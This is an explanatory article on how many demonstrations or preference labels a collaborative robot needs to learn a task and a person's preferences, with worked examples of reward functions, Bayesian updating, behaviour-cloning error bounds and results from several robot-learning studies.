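# How many demonstrations or preference labels a collaborative robot needs to learn what a person wants

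## What do demonstrations and preference labels tell a robot, and what does "enough" mean?

Collaborative robots work within reach of people, passing parts on assembly lines, moving goods in warehouses and bringing household objects to people who need help fetching them. An engineer can program such a robot to move safely, but cannot know beforehand how each person will want it to move. Researchers therefore let the robot learn from the person it works with, mainly through demonstrations and preference labels. A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour, which the person gives by guiding the robot's arm, steering the robot from a distance (teleoperation) or choosing its actions. A preference label is the person's judgement of which of two or more behaviours is better. Both take the person's time and attention, so it matters how few the robot needs.

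A robot that hands objects to a person may have two things to learn. The first is how to do the task at all. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test for handover methods, counts a handover as a success if the arm has a collision-free path to the person, the object arrives near the person's hand, the gripper keeps hold of the object, the gripper's fingers don't cover the part the person should grasp, and the arm never touches the hand. An observer can check all of this without asking the person.

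The robot may also have to learn how this particular person wants the task done. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), Dennler, Shi and colleagues give the example of one user who wants an item as quickly as possible and another who prefers cautious motion. Among the participants quoted in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), six wanted a robot to keep sharper utensils farther from a person, one wanted the knife very far away and the fork at half an arm's length, and one did not care where the spoon went. *Assistax* (2025), a simulated benchmark for assistive robots, scores the task separately from how well the robot keeps to the person's preferred force, speed and number of contacts.

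The number of examples a robot needs depends on what it can already do. A robot that hands things over reliably only has to learn the person's preferences, while one that starts from nothing also has to learn how to hand things over. A count measured on one of these robots is a poor guide to how many examples the other needs.

### A score for behaviour

To compute with what a person wants, researchers need a way to write it down. A trajectory is one complete run of robot behaviour, a sequence of states (where the arm is, how fast it moves) and actions (what the motors do next). A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its speed or its distance from the person's body. A reward function turns the features into a single score that stands for how much the user wants that trajectory. The usual form is a weighted sum, and the weights are the numbers that say how much each feature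 counts for a given user:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance

Real systems use more terms. The simulated arm in *QuickLAP* (2025), which carries a block past obstacles, has seven features, including nearness to the target zone (weight 25), clearance from one obstacle (10) and speed (1).

Suppose a user's weights are −0.6 on speed and 0.8 on distance from the body, so they dislike fast handovers and like the arm to keep away. Handover A is quick and close, with features (0.8, 0.3). Handover B is slower and leaves more room, with features (0.4, 0.5). A's reward is −0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.24, and B's is −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. The user prefers B by a margin of 0.40.

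Dennler and colleagues defend using a simple weighted sum because the features themselves can be as complex as one likes, and a program may even learn them from data. But if the features leave out something the person cares about, no number of labels will give it a weight.

A robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to get a policy from demonstrations. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions, without inferring a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains the demonstrations, and the robot then looks for behaviour that scores well under it. Preference labels are normally used to infer a reward function too.

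### How an answer shifts the robot's belief

People do not always pick what they like best. They misjudge, they get tired, or they see hardly any difference. The standard choice model allows for this with a rationality coefficient, written β, which says how reliably a user's choices follow their own reward function. The probability that the user chooses a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × reward), which for the two handovers means

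P(B) = exp(β × R(B)) / [exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))]

At β = 0 the user might as well toss a coin, and as β grows the user picks the higher-scoring trajectory almost every time. With the margin of 0.40 above, a user with β = 5 picks B with probability 0.88. A user with β = 1 picks B with probability 0.60, although the two users want exactly the same thing. Only β multiplied by the margin enters the formula, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. To keep the two apart, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, limit the length of the weight vector to one. (The weights in the example have a length of exactly one.)

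The robot does not know the weights, so it holds a belief, which is a probability for every candidate set of weights. After each answer it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability of the answer under that candidate. Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in two candidates, the cautious weights above and the weights (0.8, −0.6) of a hurried user who likes speed and does not mind the arm coming close. The user picks B. If β is 5, that answer has a probability of 0.88 under the cautious weights and 0.10 under the hurried weights, so the belief in the cautious weights rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If β is 1, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.39, and the belief rises only to 0.60. Five such answers would bring it to 0.89. The robot can therefore need five times as many labels from one person as from another with the same wishes, even when both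 face the same queries (a query is the set of trajectories that the user compares to give one label).

The multiplication is valid only if each answer is independent of the others once the weights are fixed, which Bıyık and colleagues assume. This assumption is more convenient than safe, because someone who answers the same query five times may make the same mistake each time. Using a single β also assumes that the user attends equally to every feature. This model was in routine use by 2020 and is still current, but *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) relaxes that assumption with a separate β for each feature in each query. If a user is focused on how close the arm comes, their answer then shifts the robot's belief about distance and leaves its belief about speed mostly unchanged.

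### What each kind of example carries

The same rule covers demonstrations, except that the user now chooses among all the trajectories the robot could run, so a demonstration can carry a lot of information. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A perfect choice among 1,024 distinct handovers could carry up to ten bits, and it bears on every feature at once. A label on two trajectories carries at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, and often much less. In the example with two candidates, the user's answer carries about half a bit if β is 5 and about 0.03 bit if β is 1. Some queries yield almost no information. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of speeds in half, but nobody can answer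 it.

But the quality of a demonstration is limited by how well the person can control the robot. In a study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 participants steered a real robot arm from a keyboard, and many struggled to control it. People also may not want the robot to behave as they do. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people want their autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive. The model represents this unreliability with a low β. Bıyık and colleagues set it at 0.02 for demonstrations in most of their experiments, while their basic rule for labels amounts to β = 1. Palan and colleagues call preference queries "comparatively more accurate but less informative than demonstrations".

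Later work has not overturned that judgement. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, a review of his group's research, Bıyık still describes expert demonstrations as slow and costly to collect. He describes labels as easy to give, but each one gives the robot only a little information, so it may need more rounds of interaction with labels than with demonstrations. The total number of bits the robot needs depends on the number of features and how precisely it must know their weights.

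### Measures of "enough"

A robot has enough examples when its learned behaviour passes a chosen threshold on some measure. Studies use different measures, so a number that is enough by one may not be enough by another.

Researchers usually measure task performance by the success rate, the share of attempts that meet fixed conditions such as the five for handovers. Success rates are easy to compare between robots, but they depend on where they are measured. Zhang and colleagues tested four handover methods in simulation and then with 30 people, in 600 trials. The method that ranked first in simulation also ranked first with people, at 73.3%, but the one that ranked second in simulation, at 66.2%, ranked last with people, at 56.7%. Zhang and colleagues also report that the five conditions taken separately match users' opinions of a handover better than the overall success rate does.

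Regret is the most direct measure of how well a robot has learned what a person wants. It is the user's reward for the best available trajectory minus the user's reward for the trajectory the robot chooses. In the example, a robot that hands over in manner A when B is available has a regret of 0.40. Some researchers report the same thing as a ratio, the relative reward, where 1 is perfect. Others measure the error in the weights, usually through alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, where 1 is also a perfect match. All of these measures need the true weights, which nobody has for a real person, so researchers mostly compute them with simulated users, programs that answer from a known reward function.

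These measures can give different results even in a small example. Suppose we add a third handover, C, which is slow and very close, with features (0.1, 0.1). Suppose also that one robot has learned weights (0, 1), which reward only distance, and another has learned weights (−0.96, 0.28), which mostly reward slowness.

| Handover | Features (speed, distance) | Reward for the user (−0.6, 0.8) | Score for the distance-only robot (0, 1) | Score for the slowness robot (−0.96, 0.28) |
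|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.3) | −0.24 | 0.30 | −0.68 |
| B | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.16 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| C | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

Both robots have an alignment of 0.80 with the user and would predict two of the user's three pairwise choices correctly. But the distance-only robot picks B, as a robot with the true weights would, and has zero regret, while the slowness robot picks C and loses seven eighths of the available reward. Zero regret on these three handovers doesn't guarantee good choices among others, either. If we add a handover D that is very fast and far from the body, with features (0.9, 0.6), the distance-only robot switches to it, with a regret of 0.22. Its weight on speed was already wrong, but this didn't affect its choice among the first three handovers.

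Different weights often lead to the same behaviour in practice. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) uses the term "equivalence region" for a set of weights that share one best path, so the user cannot tell them apart. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested a driving robot with ten features on simulated users. After 20 queries, the alignment of the learned weights was only 0.86, but the relative reward was already 1, so the robot's driving had no room left to improve. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, concluded that queries meant to pin down every weight can waste the user's answers.

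It is harder to say how often the measures disagree. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) compared alignment with relative reward in three simulated problems (a mobile robot, a car and an arm that serves drinks), with 1,000 pairs of user and situation. The average correlation between the two measures was between 0.41 and 0.45, and for individual pairs it ranged from below zero to 0.96. Relative reward in one situation predicted relative reward in another well for the drinks (0.80) and poorly for the mobile robot and the car (0.44 and 0.48). The study drew the weights at random instead of learning them, so it doesn't show how far published results mislead. Still, a paper that reports only alignment, or regret in a single setting, is weak evidence that the same number of labels will be enough elsewhere.

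With real people, researchers can hold back some queries and check how well the learned reward predicts the user's answers, which doesn't require knowing the true weights. But Wilde and colleagues admit that if the model treats the user as very noisy, wrong predictions are penalised only lightly. Good predictions also don't always lead to good behaviour. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri et al. (2025) prove that a sufficiently low prediction error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic sets of data on which regret can still be high. The robot chooses the behaviour with the highest learned reward, which may be unlike anything the user compared. For example, labels on slow handovers are a poor test of a reward function that recommends a fast one.

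Researchers can also ask people whether a robot has learned what they want. Wilde and colleagues showed each participant the best trajectory under the learned reward and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. Slider answers, which let users indicate how much better one trajectory was than another, predicted later choices significantly better than plain choices did, but participants' ratings of the final trajectories did not differ significantly between the two methods. The task may have been too simple to show a difference, as Wilde and colleagues suggest, or users may not have noticed the extra accuracy.

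Dennler and colleagues point out that when a robot chooses queries only for how much it will learn from the answers, the trajectories it shows near the end of learning score close to zero with the user, because those are the ones it cannot rank with its nearly correct estimate of the user's preferences. The person then sees no progress even though the estimate is improving, and may well stop teaching.

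Teaching time is the remaining measure, and the number of examples is a poor guide to it. Participants in the study by Palan and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to teach an arm with seven joints a reaching task. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues describe, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query, so participants waited more than eleven minutes over 15 queries, and several complained. Generating several queries at once can shorten the wait, and Bıyık's review reports that doing so sharply reduced query-generation time in robot simulations. The user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for designing better queries, stopped at six queries per task and measured mental demand and ease of answering as well as the accuracy of the learned reward.

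Bıyık and colleagues account for the person's effort by giving every query a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking once no remaining query is expected to yield enough information to outweigh its penalty. The designer still has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth. A robot that learns from demonstrations alone needs a different stopping rule.

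## How many demonstrations does a robot need to copy a task?

The simplest way to copy a task is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. A person steers the arm through the task several times while a computer records, many times a second, the camera images, the joint positions and the person's next command. Engineers then use these records to train a neural network, called the policy, to predict the command from the images and joint positions. When the robot works alone, the computer feeds live images and joint positions into the policy, sends the predicted command to the motors and repeats this until the task is over.

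One demonstration can yield hundreds of training examples. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded an arm picking up a ball, and the average demonstration lasted 17 seconds and produced 514 examples. Nearly all 514 show the ball in the same place under the same light, so twelve demonstrations give about 6,000 examples but only twelve ball positions. The number of demonstrations a robot needs therefore depends mostly on how many different situations they cover.

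### How small errors compound

Coverage matters because the robot's own mistakes lead it into situations that no demonstration shows. Suppose the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left on its way to the ball. If the person never drifted there, the recordings contain no command for getting back, so the robot's next prediction is less reliable and the gripper may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell put a bound on this damage in 2010. Let a task last H steps, let the robot lose up to one point for every step it gets wrong, and let ε be the chance of a wrong command at a typical step of a demonstrated run. If the robot recovers from each mistake at once, it loses about εH points. In the worst case it never recovers, so a mistake at step t costs all the steps that remain:

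expected loss ≈ ε × [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] ≈ ε × H² / 2

If the robot gives one wrong command in a thousand over a 514-step run, it loses about half a step in the good case and about 132 steps, a quarter of the run, in the worst case. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss can grow this fast in a system with only three states.

To get from there to a number of demonstrations, we need to know how ε shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In the standard analysis, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out before revising it, ε is at most of the order of log|Π| / n. Here n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of different policies that the training could produce. (Longer demonstrations don't reduce ε, because the steps within one demonstration depend on one another.) The loss is then at most of the order of

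H² × log|Π| / n

so a task twice as long could need four times as many demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues showed that the H² can be avoided when a policy is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more the less probability it gave to the demonstrated command. The H² falls to H if the same policy is used at every step, the network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. If, in addition, the score depends only on whether the task succeeds, the maximum score is one point however long the task takes, and H drops out altogether. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the copy and the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the run.

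The demonstrators in those tests were programs, though, and people steering an arm do not always give the same command in the same state. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary, the H² returns if every step is scored, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. For example, a robot can try again after closing its gripper a centimetre short of a ball, but not after knocking the ball off the table.

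These bounds leave out constants, so they don't give the number of demonstrations a real arm needs, but they suggest two ways to reduce it. One is to choose tasks or grippers that tolerate mistakes. The other is to narrow the set of policies the robot has to choose from, either by pretraining the network on other robots' data or by building in engineers' knowledge of the task. Experiments on real arms have now tried both pretraining and built-in knowledge.

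### From 12 to 200 demonstrations of one task

Cowling used a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, with two red balls nearby as distractors. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations. Cowling held back 25 and arranged the other 200 in sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones.

Cowling trained four kinds of policy on these sets. ACT, a network that predicts the next 100 commands at once, and Diffusion Policy, which starts from random commands and refines them in steps, learned the task from scratch, except for an image encoder already trained on ordinary photographs. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction along with the camera images. Their developers had trained them on images, text and recordings from other robots, and Cowling fine-tuned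 them on the ball task. Most cells in the table combine results from several models that differ only in the randomness of training, all tested on the same ten ball layouts.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/40 (0–13%) | 16/40 (26–55%) | 2/40 (1–17%) | 0/20 (0–16%) |
| 25 | 11/40 (16–43%) | 28/40 (55–82%) | 4/40 (4–23%) | 6/20 (15–52%) |
| 50 | 18/40 (31–60%) | 27/40 (52–80%) | 21/40 (37–67%) | 25/50 (37–63%) |
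| 100 | 37/40 (80–97%) | 30/40 (60–86%) | 14/40 (22–50%) | 6/30 (10–37%) |
| 200 | 35/40 (74–95%) | 29/40 (57–84%) | 15/40 (24–53%) | 12/30 (25–58%) |

Each cell gives successes over runs, with the 95% interval for the success rate in brackets.

ACT improved most steeply, with each doubling of the demonstrations multiplying its odds of success by 3.9. Each added batch of demonstrations also moved the failures to a later stage of the task. With 12 demonstrations, the gripper usually closed beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but lost its grip in about a quarter of the runs. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 runs, including some on extra layouts.

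π0.5 began much further along. After 12 demonstrations it already reached the ball in 27 of 40 runs, against 6 of 60 for ACT, which is the kind of advantage that pretraining should give. From 25 demonstrations onwards it stayed near 70%, and most of its remaining failures were in grasping. Its lead over ACT was 43 percentage points at 25 demonstrations. At 100 ACT was 18 points ahead, though chance could explain a gap of that size. Earlier comparisons on low-cost arms had put the pretrained models ahead, and Cowling suggests that the answer may depend on how many demonstrations a comparison uses.

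π0.5's flat curve after 25 demonstrations may mean that it had nothing left to learn or that it had too little training. Cowling gave every model of a given kind the same number of training steps, so models with more demonstrations went over each one fewer times. π0.5 made about 31 passes over the data with 12 demonstrations and only about two with 200. Cowling's firmer conclusion is that ACT needs between 50 and 100 demonstrations to learn this task with its default settings.

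The other two curves partly reflect pauses at the start of the recordings, not only the number of demonstrations. The operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy predicts only 1.6 seconds ahead, so for the opening moments of most demonstrations the correct prediction was to stay still. Trained on the original recordings, it never moved the arm in 106 of 110 runs, and using 200 demonstrations hardly helped. The table shows the results after Cowling cut the opening pauses, when the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 runs. The dip at 100 demonstrations comes mostly from one of the two trained models, which failed all 20 of its runs.

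SmolVLA, which trained on the uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200 runs. With 50 or more demonstrations, it succeeded in about two thirds of the runs it did start. ACT and π0.5 trained on the same recordings and always started. Cowling has no explanation that fits all four models.

The way engineers fine-tune a model can matter even more. Cowling first adapted π0.5 by training small add-on modules that amount to 0.07% of its weights, and the model succeeded in 4 of 110 runs. Cowling then trained the whole part of the network that produces actions, using the same 200 demonstrations and number of training steps, and the model succeeded in 130 of 200 runs. Someone who had tried only the add-on modules might have concluded that 200 demonstrations were far too few.

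### What 40 runs can prove

A result of 37 successes in 40 runs is a success rate of 92.5%, but the true rate, which we would see after thousands of runs, could be well above or below that. Cowling uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit the result. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

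For p = 0.925 and n = 40 this gives 0.888 ± 0.086, or about 80% to 97%. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed at least 37 times in about 3% of such tests. A person working beside the robot would notice the difference between 80% and 97%, because the robot would fail about one attempt in five at the lower rate and one in 33 at the higher. Even after 40 successes in 40 attempts, the lower end of the interval would be 91%, and after 10 in 10 it would be 72%.

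Comparing two policies takes many test runs. Cowling estimates that with 40 runs each, differences smaller than about 25 percentage points could be chance. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same ten layouts, the two scores differed by two successes on average, and a third of the layouts changed from success to failure or back. So a team that compares policies trained on 50 and 60 demonstrations, with ten runs each, will learn almost nothing about whether the extra ten demonstrations helped.

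The interval also applies only to the conditions tested. Cowling used one task, one arm and one operator, though the demonstrator's skill also matters, and tested only layouts within the area the demonstrations covered. The tests had about half the light of the recordings but used the same ball, basket and table.

### New objects, and tasks taught once

New objects and rooms call for a different kind of coverage. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a policy's ability to handle new objects and environments follows an approximate power law in the number of objects and environments in its training, and that this variety matters more than the number of demonstrations in each. (On a power law, each doubling has the same proportional effect.)

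Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, trained a single behaviour-cloning policy on 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks. It did about as well as the same kind of policy trained on 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. The two sets also differed in the skills they covered, so the fourfold saving may not come only from spreading demonstrations over more tasks. The result still suggests that a team with a fixed budget would do better to collect a few demonstrations on each of many objects than many on each of a few.

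Dreczkowski and colleagues then reduced the number to one demonstration per task by dividing each task into two phases. In the alignment phase, the gripper moves to the right position relative to the object, and in the interaction phase, it manipulates the object. To insert a plug, for example, the robot brings it in front of the socket by any route during alignment, then pushes it in during interaction. The operator moves the gripper to where the interaction starts and records only the interaction.

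When the robot has to do a task, their system, MT3, first searches its stored demonstrations. It uses the written instruction to find those of the same skill and picks the one whose object is most like the present object in shape and position. It then estimates how the object in front of it has shifted and turned compared with the object in the demonstration, and applies the same change to the gripper:

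gripper's starting pose now = change in the object's pose × gripper's starting pose in the demonstration

MT3 uses an ordinary motion planner to move the arm to the required pose (position and orientation), then replays the recorded gripper movements. If a mug stands 20 cm further left and has turned by 40°, the whole movement shifts and turns by the same amount. MT3 calculates this change, whereas a behaviour-cloning policy has to learn it from demonstrations of mugs in many places. MT3 also makes no new predictions during the interaction, so small prediction errors can't build up at that stage.

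In tests on four skills, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than every alternative with 50, including the single behaviour-cloning policy. The objects could face any direction, which is particularly hard for behaviour cloning with few examples. At 50 demonstrations, methods that split the task had levelled off but the single policy was still improving quickly, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough data.

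A robot using MT3 received one demonstration of each of 1,000 everyday tasks, which involved 402 objects. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours, or about a minute per task. The robot succeeded in 78.25% of 2,000 runs on these tasks and in 68% of 200 runs on 100 further tasks that nobody had demonstrated, for which it used the demonstration for the most similar object. A demonstration of one task could also help with another, since the 1,000 tasks came from 534 narrower skills, an average of about two demonstrations per skill.

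The count of one demonstration excludes the data behind MT3's other parts. The programs that compare shapes and estimate poses had already trained on a separate dataset, and the system uses existing models to find objects in the camera image. Each task was also run only twice. The average over 2,000 runs is precise to about two percentage points, but for any single task, two successes in two runs are compatible with a true rate of 34%. The study therefore shows that one demonstration is often enough across everyday tasks, but not that it will be enough for a particular user's task.

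MT3 succeeded more than 80% of the time on tasks that tolerate small errors, such as wiping, stirring and placing. It did worse on tasks that need millimetre precision, such as putting a plug in a socket. It could miss a small feature that shows which way an object faces, like a kettle's spout, and approach the object from the wrong side. Soft objects were difficult because two that look alike, such as two backpacks, can bend differently. Dreczkowski and colleagues traced 22.3% of failures on taught tasks to choosing the wrong demonstration, 23.9% to errors in estimating the pose and 19.5% to errors in picking out the object from the image. Another 20.2% occurred when the robot was already holding an object that sat differently in the gripper than it had in the demonstration.

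The robot cannot correct any of these errors during the interaction, because a replay doesn't respond to what happens. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test the robot with obstacles in its path, and they expect that a replay would hit them. This is a serious limitation for a robot that works with people, since the person's hand may be in a different place each time.

### Tasks shared with a person

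In a shared task the robot also has to respond to its partner. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies for three assembly tasks, in which the robot places blocks to match the person's or hands over screwdrivers, bolts and parts. They recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, with one person doing the human part while another steered the robot. A demonstration of the longest task, assembling a radio, took 5.5 minutes on average, so 100 of them took two people more than nine hours each, compared with less than an hour of one person's time for Cowling's 200 ball demonstrations.

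Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 and compared it with a network trained from scratch, running each model ten times on each of two of the tasks. π0.5 completed every run. The network trained from scratch completed 95% of the steps in the block task, but only half of the runs in which it helped a person assemble a small chair. The person could attach the seat or the back first, and the demonstrations were split evenly between the two orders, but the network succeeded with only one of them.

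No partner in these tests had taken part in the demonstrations, so π0.5's results include the effect of a new person. But Xu and colleagues did not run the robot with its original partners, so we don't know how much the change of partner hurt its performance. In their user study, 16 people who were new to the robot assembled the radio with it twice, under different settings. Everyone finished both times, but the robot failed about once per assembly in a way that required someone to reset it. Participants rated its usability below average, and Xu and colleagues suggest these failures may be the reason.

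Some of the errors happened in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. In one of the two settings, the robot bumped participants' hands eight times in 16 assemblies, mostly lightly. Most of the bumps happened when people held their hand near the edge of the camera's view and higher than the partners in the demonstrations had. Xu and colleagues think that clearer instructions on where to hold the hand, or demonstrations with more varied hand positions, might have prevented many of the bumps.

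Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 demonstrations of the radio task and ran each version five times with a new partner. With 20 demonstrations, it made no errors in handling objects by itself, but handovers took up to 60 demonstrations to become reliable. Xu and colleagues suspect that π0.5's pretraining data contained many examples of robots handling objects and no handovers to people. Five runs per version are few, since even five perfect runs are compatible with a true success rate of 57%. But as with the ball, the pattern suggests that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations needed for the things it covered.

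The result is hard to reconcile with π0.5's success rate at gripping a ball, which stayed near 70% even with 200 demonstrations. Training may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues trained all of the model's weights for 25,000 steps, while Cowling trained part of them for 6,000. The arms, grippers and objects also differed, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

More demonstrations may also fail to teach a robot when to wait. π0.5 plans its commands in sequences, in this case 1.6 seconds long. Some sequences in the demonstrations begin while the robot is waiting and end after the person has put out a hand. The camera image at the start of such a sequence shows a person who isn't ready, so the network learns that the arm may move soon anyway. Xu and colleagues had a partner sit still for five minutes while the robot held an object. The robot handed over the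 object too early 2.8 times on average when it carried out each planned sequence to the end before planning again, and 0.1 times when it planned again after every four commands.

Xu and colleagues report that more recordings of waiting can make such false starts less likely but do not remove the cause. Engineers cannot cut the pauses, as Cowling did for the ball task, because waiting is part of this job. Xu's team instead wrote software that finds the waiting positions in the existing demonstrations and pulls the arm back towards them until the person is clearly ready. This correction reduced early handovers in the same test from 2.8 to zero, with no new demonstrations.

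A robot can learn to work with people from demonstrations that don't involve a robot. In *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026) used an existing dataset of 31 pairs of people carrying a stretcher-like object around obstacles to train a network to predict how a pair will move the object next. A mobile robot then used these predictions while carrying a storage box with a person. Over 108 trials with six members of the research group, people did 59.2% less physical work than with a robot that only yielded to their pushes, and 20.4% less than with one that followed a conventional planner. The study did not vary the number of pairs, so it doesn't show how few would have been enough, but it does show that a robot can learn to work with new people without any demonstrations from them.

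### What a demonstration count leaves out

All of these studies count a task as learned when the robot completes it. But a demonstration also records how fast the operator moved, how close the gripper came to the other person and what path it took. Behaviour cloning copies these habits along with the task, so a robot trained on a brisk operator's demonstrations will tend to move briskly with every user, whether or not they like it.

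In a user study by Xu and colleagues, all 16 participants finished assembling a radio with a robot under two settings of the same trained policy. Eleven preferred the setting in which the robot planned less often, mentioning that it was smoother and faster, and the other five preferred more frequent planning because it felt more accurate. The robot could not have learned which setting a given participant wanted from another hundred demonstrations of how to assemble a radio. It would have to infer a reward function for that person.

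## How can a robot tell that it has seen enough demonstrations to know what a person wants?

Engineers can test whether a robot has learned to pick up a ball by counting its successes, but they can't test whether it has learned what a person wants in the same way, because they cannot look up the person's reward function. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of someone who shows a robot once how to put a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want the vase in the middle, above a cup that is already there, or anywhere on the table. If the robot settles on one of these explanations, it may put the vase in the wrong place when the cup moves. To know whether it needs another demonstration, the robot has to keep track of which explanations are still plausible and work out how much worse it would do by acting on the wrong one.

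### Many candidate reward functions

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, the robot keeps many candidate reward functions and gives each a probability according to how well it explains the demonstrations. The calculation uses the same choice model as for preference labels, except that the user chooses an action at each step instead of a whole trajectory. Because an action also affects later rewards, the formula uses Q, the total reward the robot would collect under a given candidate by taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less in this total because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts for about a third of its value.

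P(action) = exp(β × Q(action)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The robot multiplies these probabilities over all the demonstrated actions and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as it does after a preference label.

Suppose an arm is bringing a cup to a person and can either pass over a laptop or go round it. Under a careful candidate, going round has a Q of 1 and passing over has a Q of 0. Under a hurried candidate, the values are reversed. The robot starts with equal belief in both, β is 2, and the person steers round the laptop. That choice has a probability of 0.88 under the careful candidate and 0.12 under the hurried one, so the robot's belief in the careful candidate rises to 0.88. It rises to 0.982 if the person steers round again, and to 0.998 after a third time. With β = 1, the robot needs six demonstrations to reach 0.998.

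A robot has to judge whether it has seen enough demonstrations by looking at its current belief about what the person wants, rather than by counting them, because some demonstrations don't change that belief. For example, if the robot is considering two possible preferences and both recommend the same way of lifting a cup off a shelf, a demonstration of the lift won't help it tell which one the person holds.

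In practice, the weights can take any value, so the robot cannot list all the candidates. It samples them, usually by a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The robot starts from one set of weights, proposes a small random change, and moves to the new weights if they explain the demonstrations better, or sometimes if they explain them a little worse. Over a long run, it visits each region of possible weights roughly in proportion to the probability it assigns to that region, and the weights it visits serve as the sample.

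### A guarantee that requires 1.6 million demonstrations

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), published three years before the Bayesian method, gives a number of demonstrations that is enough in every case. The method relies on the fact that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected score depends only on the average feature totals it produces. If the robot's averages match the demonstrator's, the two score the same, whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outscores all of the robot's policies so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. It may never find the person's actual weights, but it doesn't need them for the robot to score about as well as the person.

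The demonstrations then serve only to estimate the demonstrator's average totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot scores at most ε below the demonstrator if the number of demonstrated runs, n, satisfies

n ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

where k is the number of features. Each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n independent values in a known range falls far from the true mean. Abbeel and Ng require each of the k averages to lie within ε/(2√k) of the truth, which keeps the combined error below ε/2 and leaves the other half of ε for the algorithm's own margin. The chance that any average misses is then at most 2k × exp(−nε²(1 − γ)²/2k). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

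For four features, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 8 / 0.005² = 320,000 and the second is ln 160 ≈ 5.075, so n is 1,624,056. The size of n depends mostly on the precision, ε. Halving ε quadruples n, while lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases it by only about a third.

The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the totals. It allows for a demonstrator whose totals jump between 0 and 20 from one run to the next, but a person who knows the task will do much the same thing each time. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible set of weights, including those the demonstrations have already made implausible. The formula treats each run as just one more measurement of the averages and ignores what the person could have done instead. The Bayesian robot learned so much from one detour round a laptop because it took those alternatives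 into account.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than their formula gives. In a simulated grid with 128 × 128 cells and 64 features, their algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrated runs, whereas the formula gives about a billion with the same ε and δ. They also used two minutes of driving per style to teach a simulated car five driving styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. They judged by eye that the car had reproduced every style, and they chose the final policy by inspecting those the algorithm had produced.

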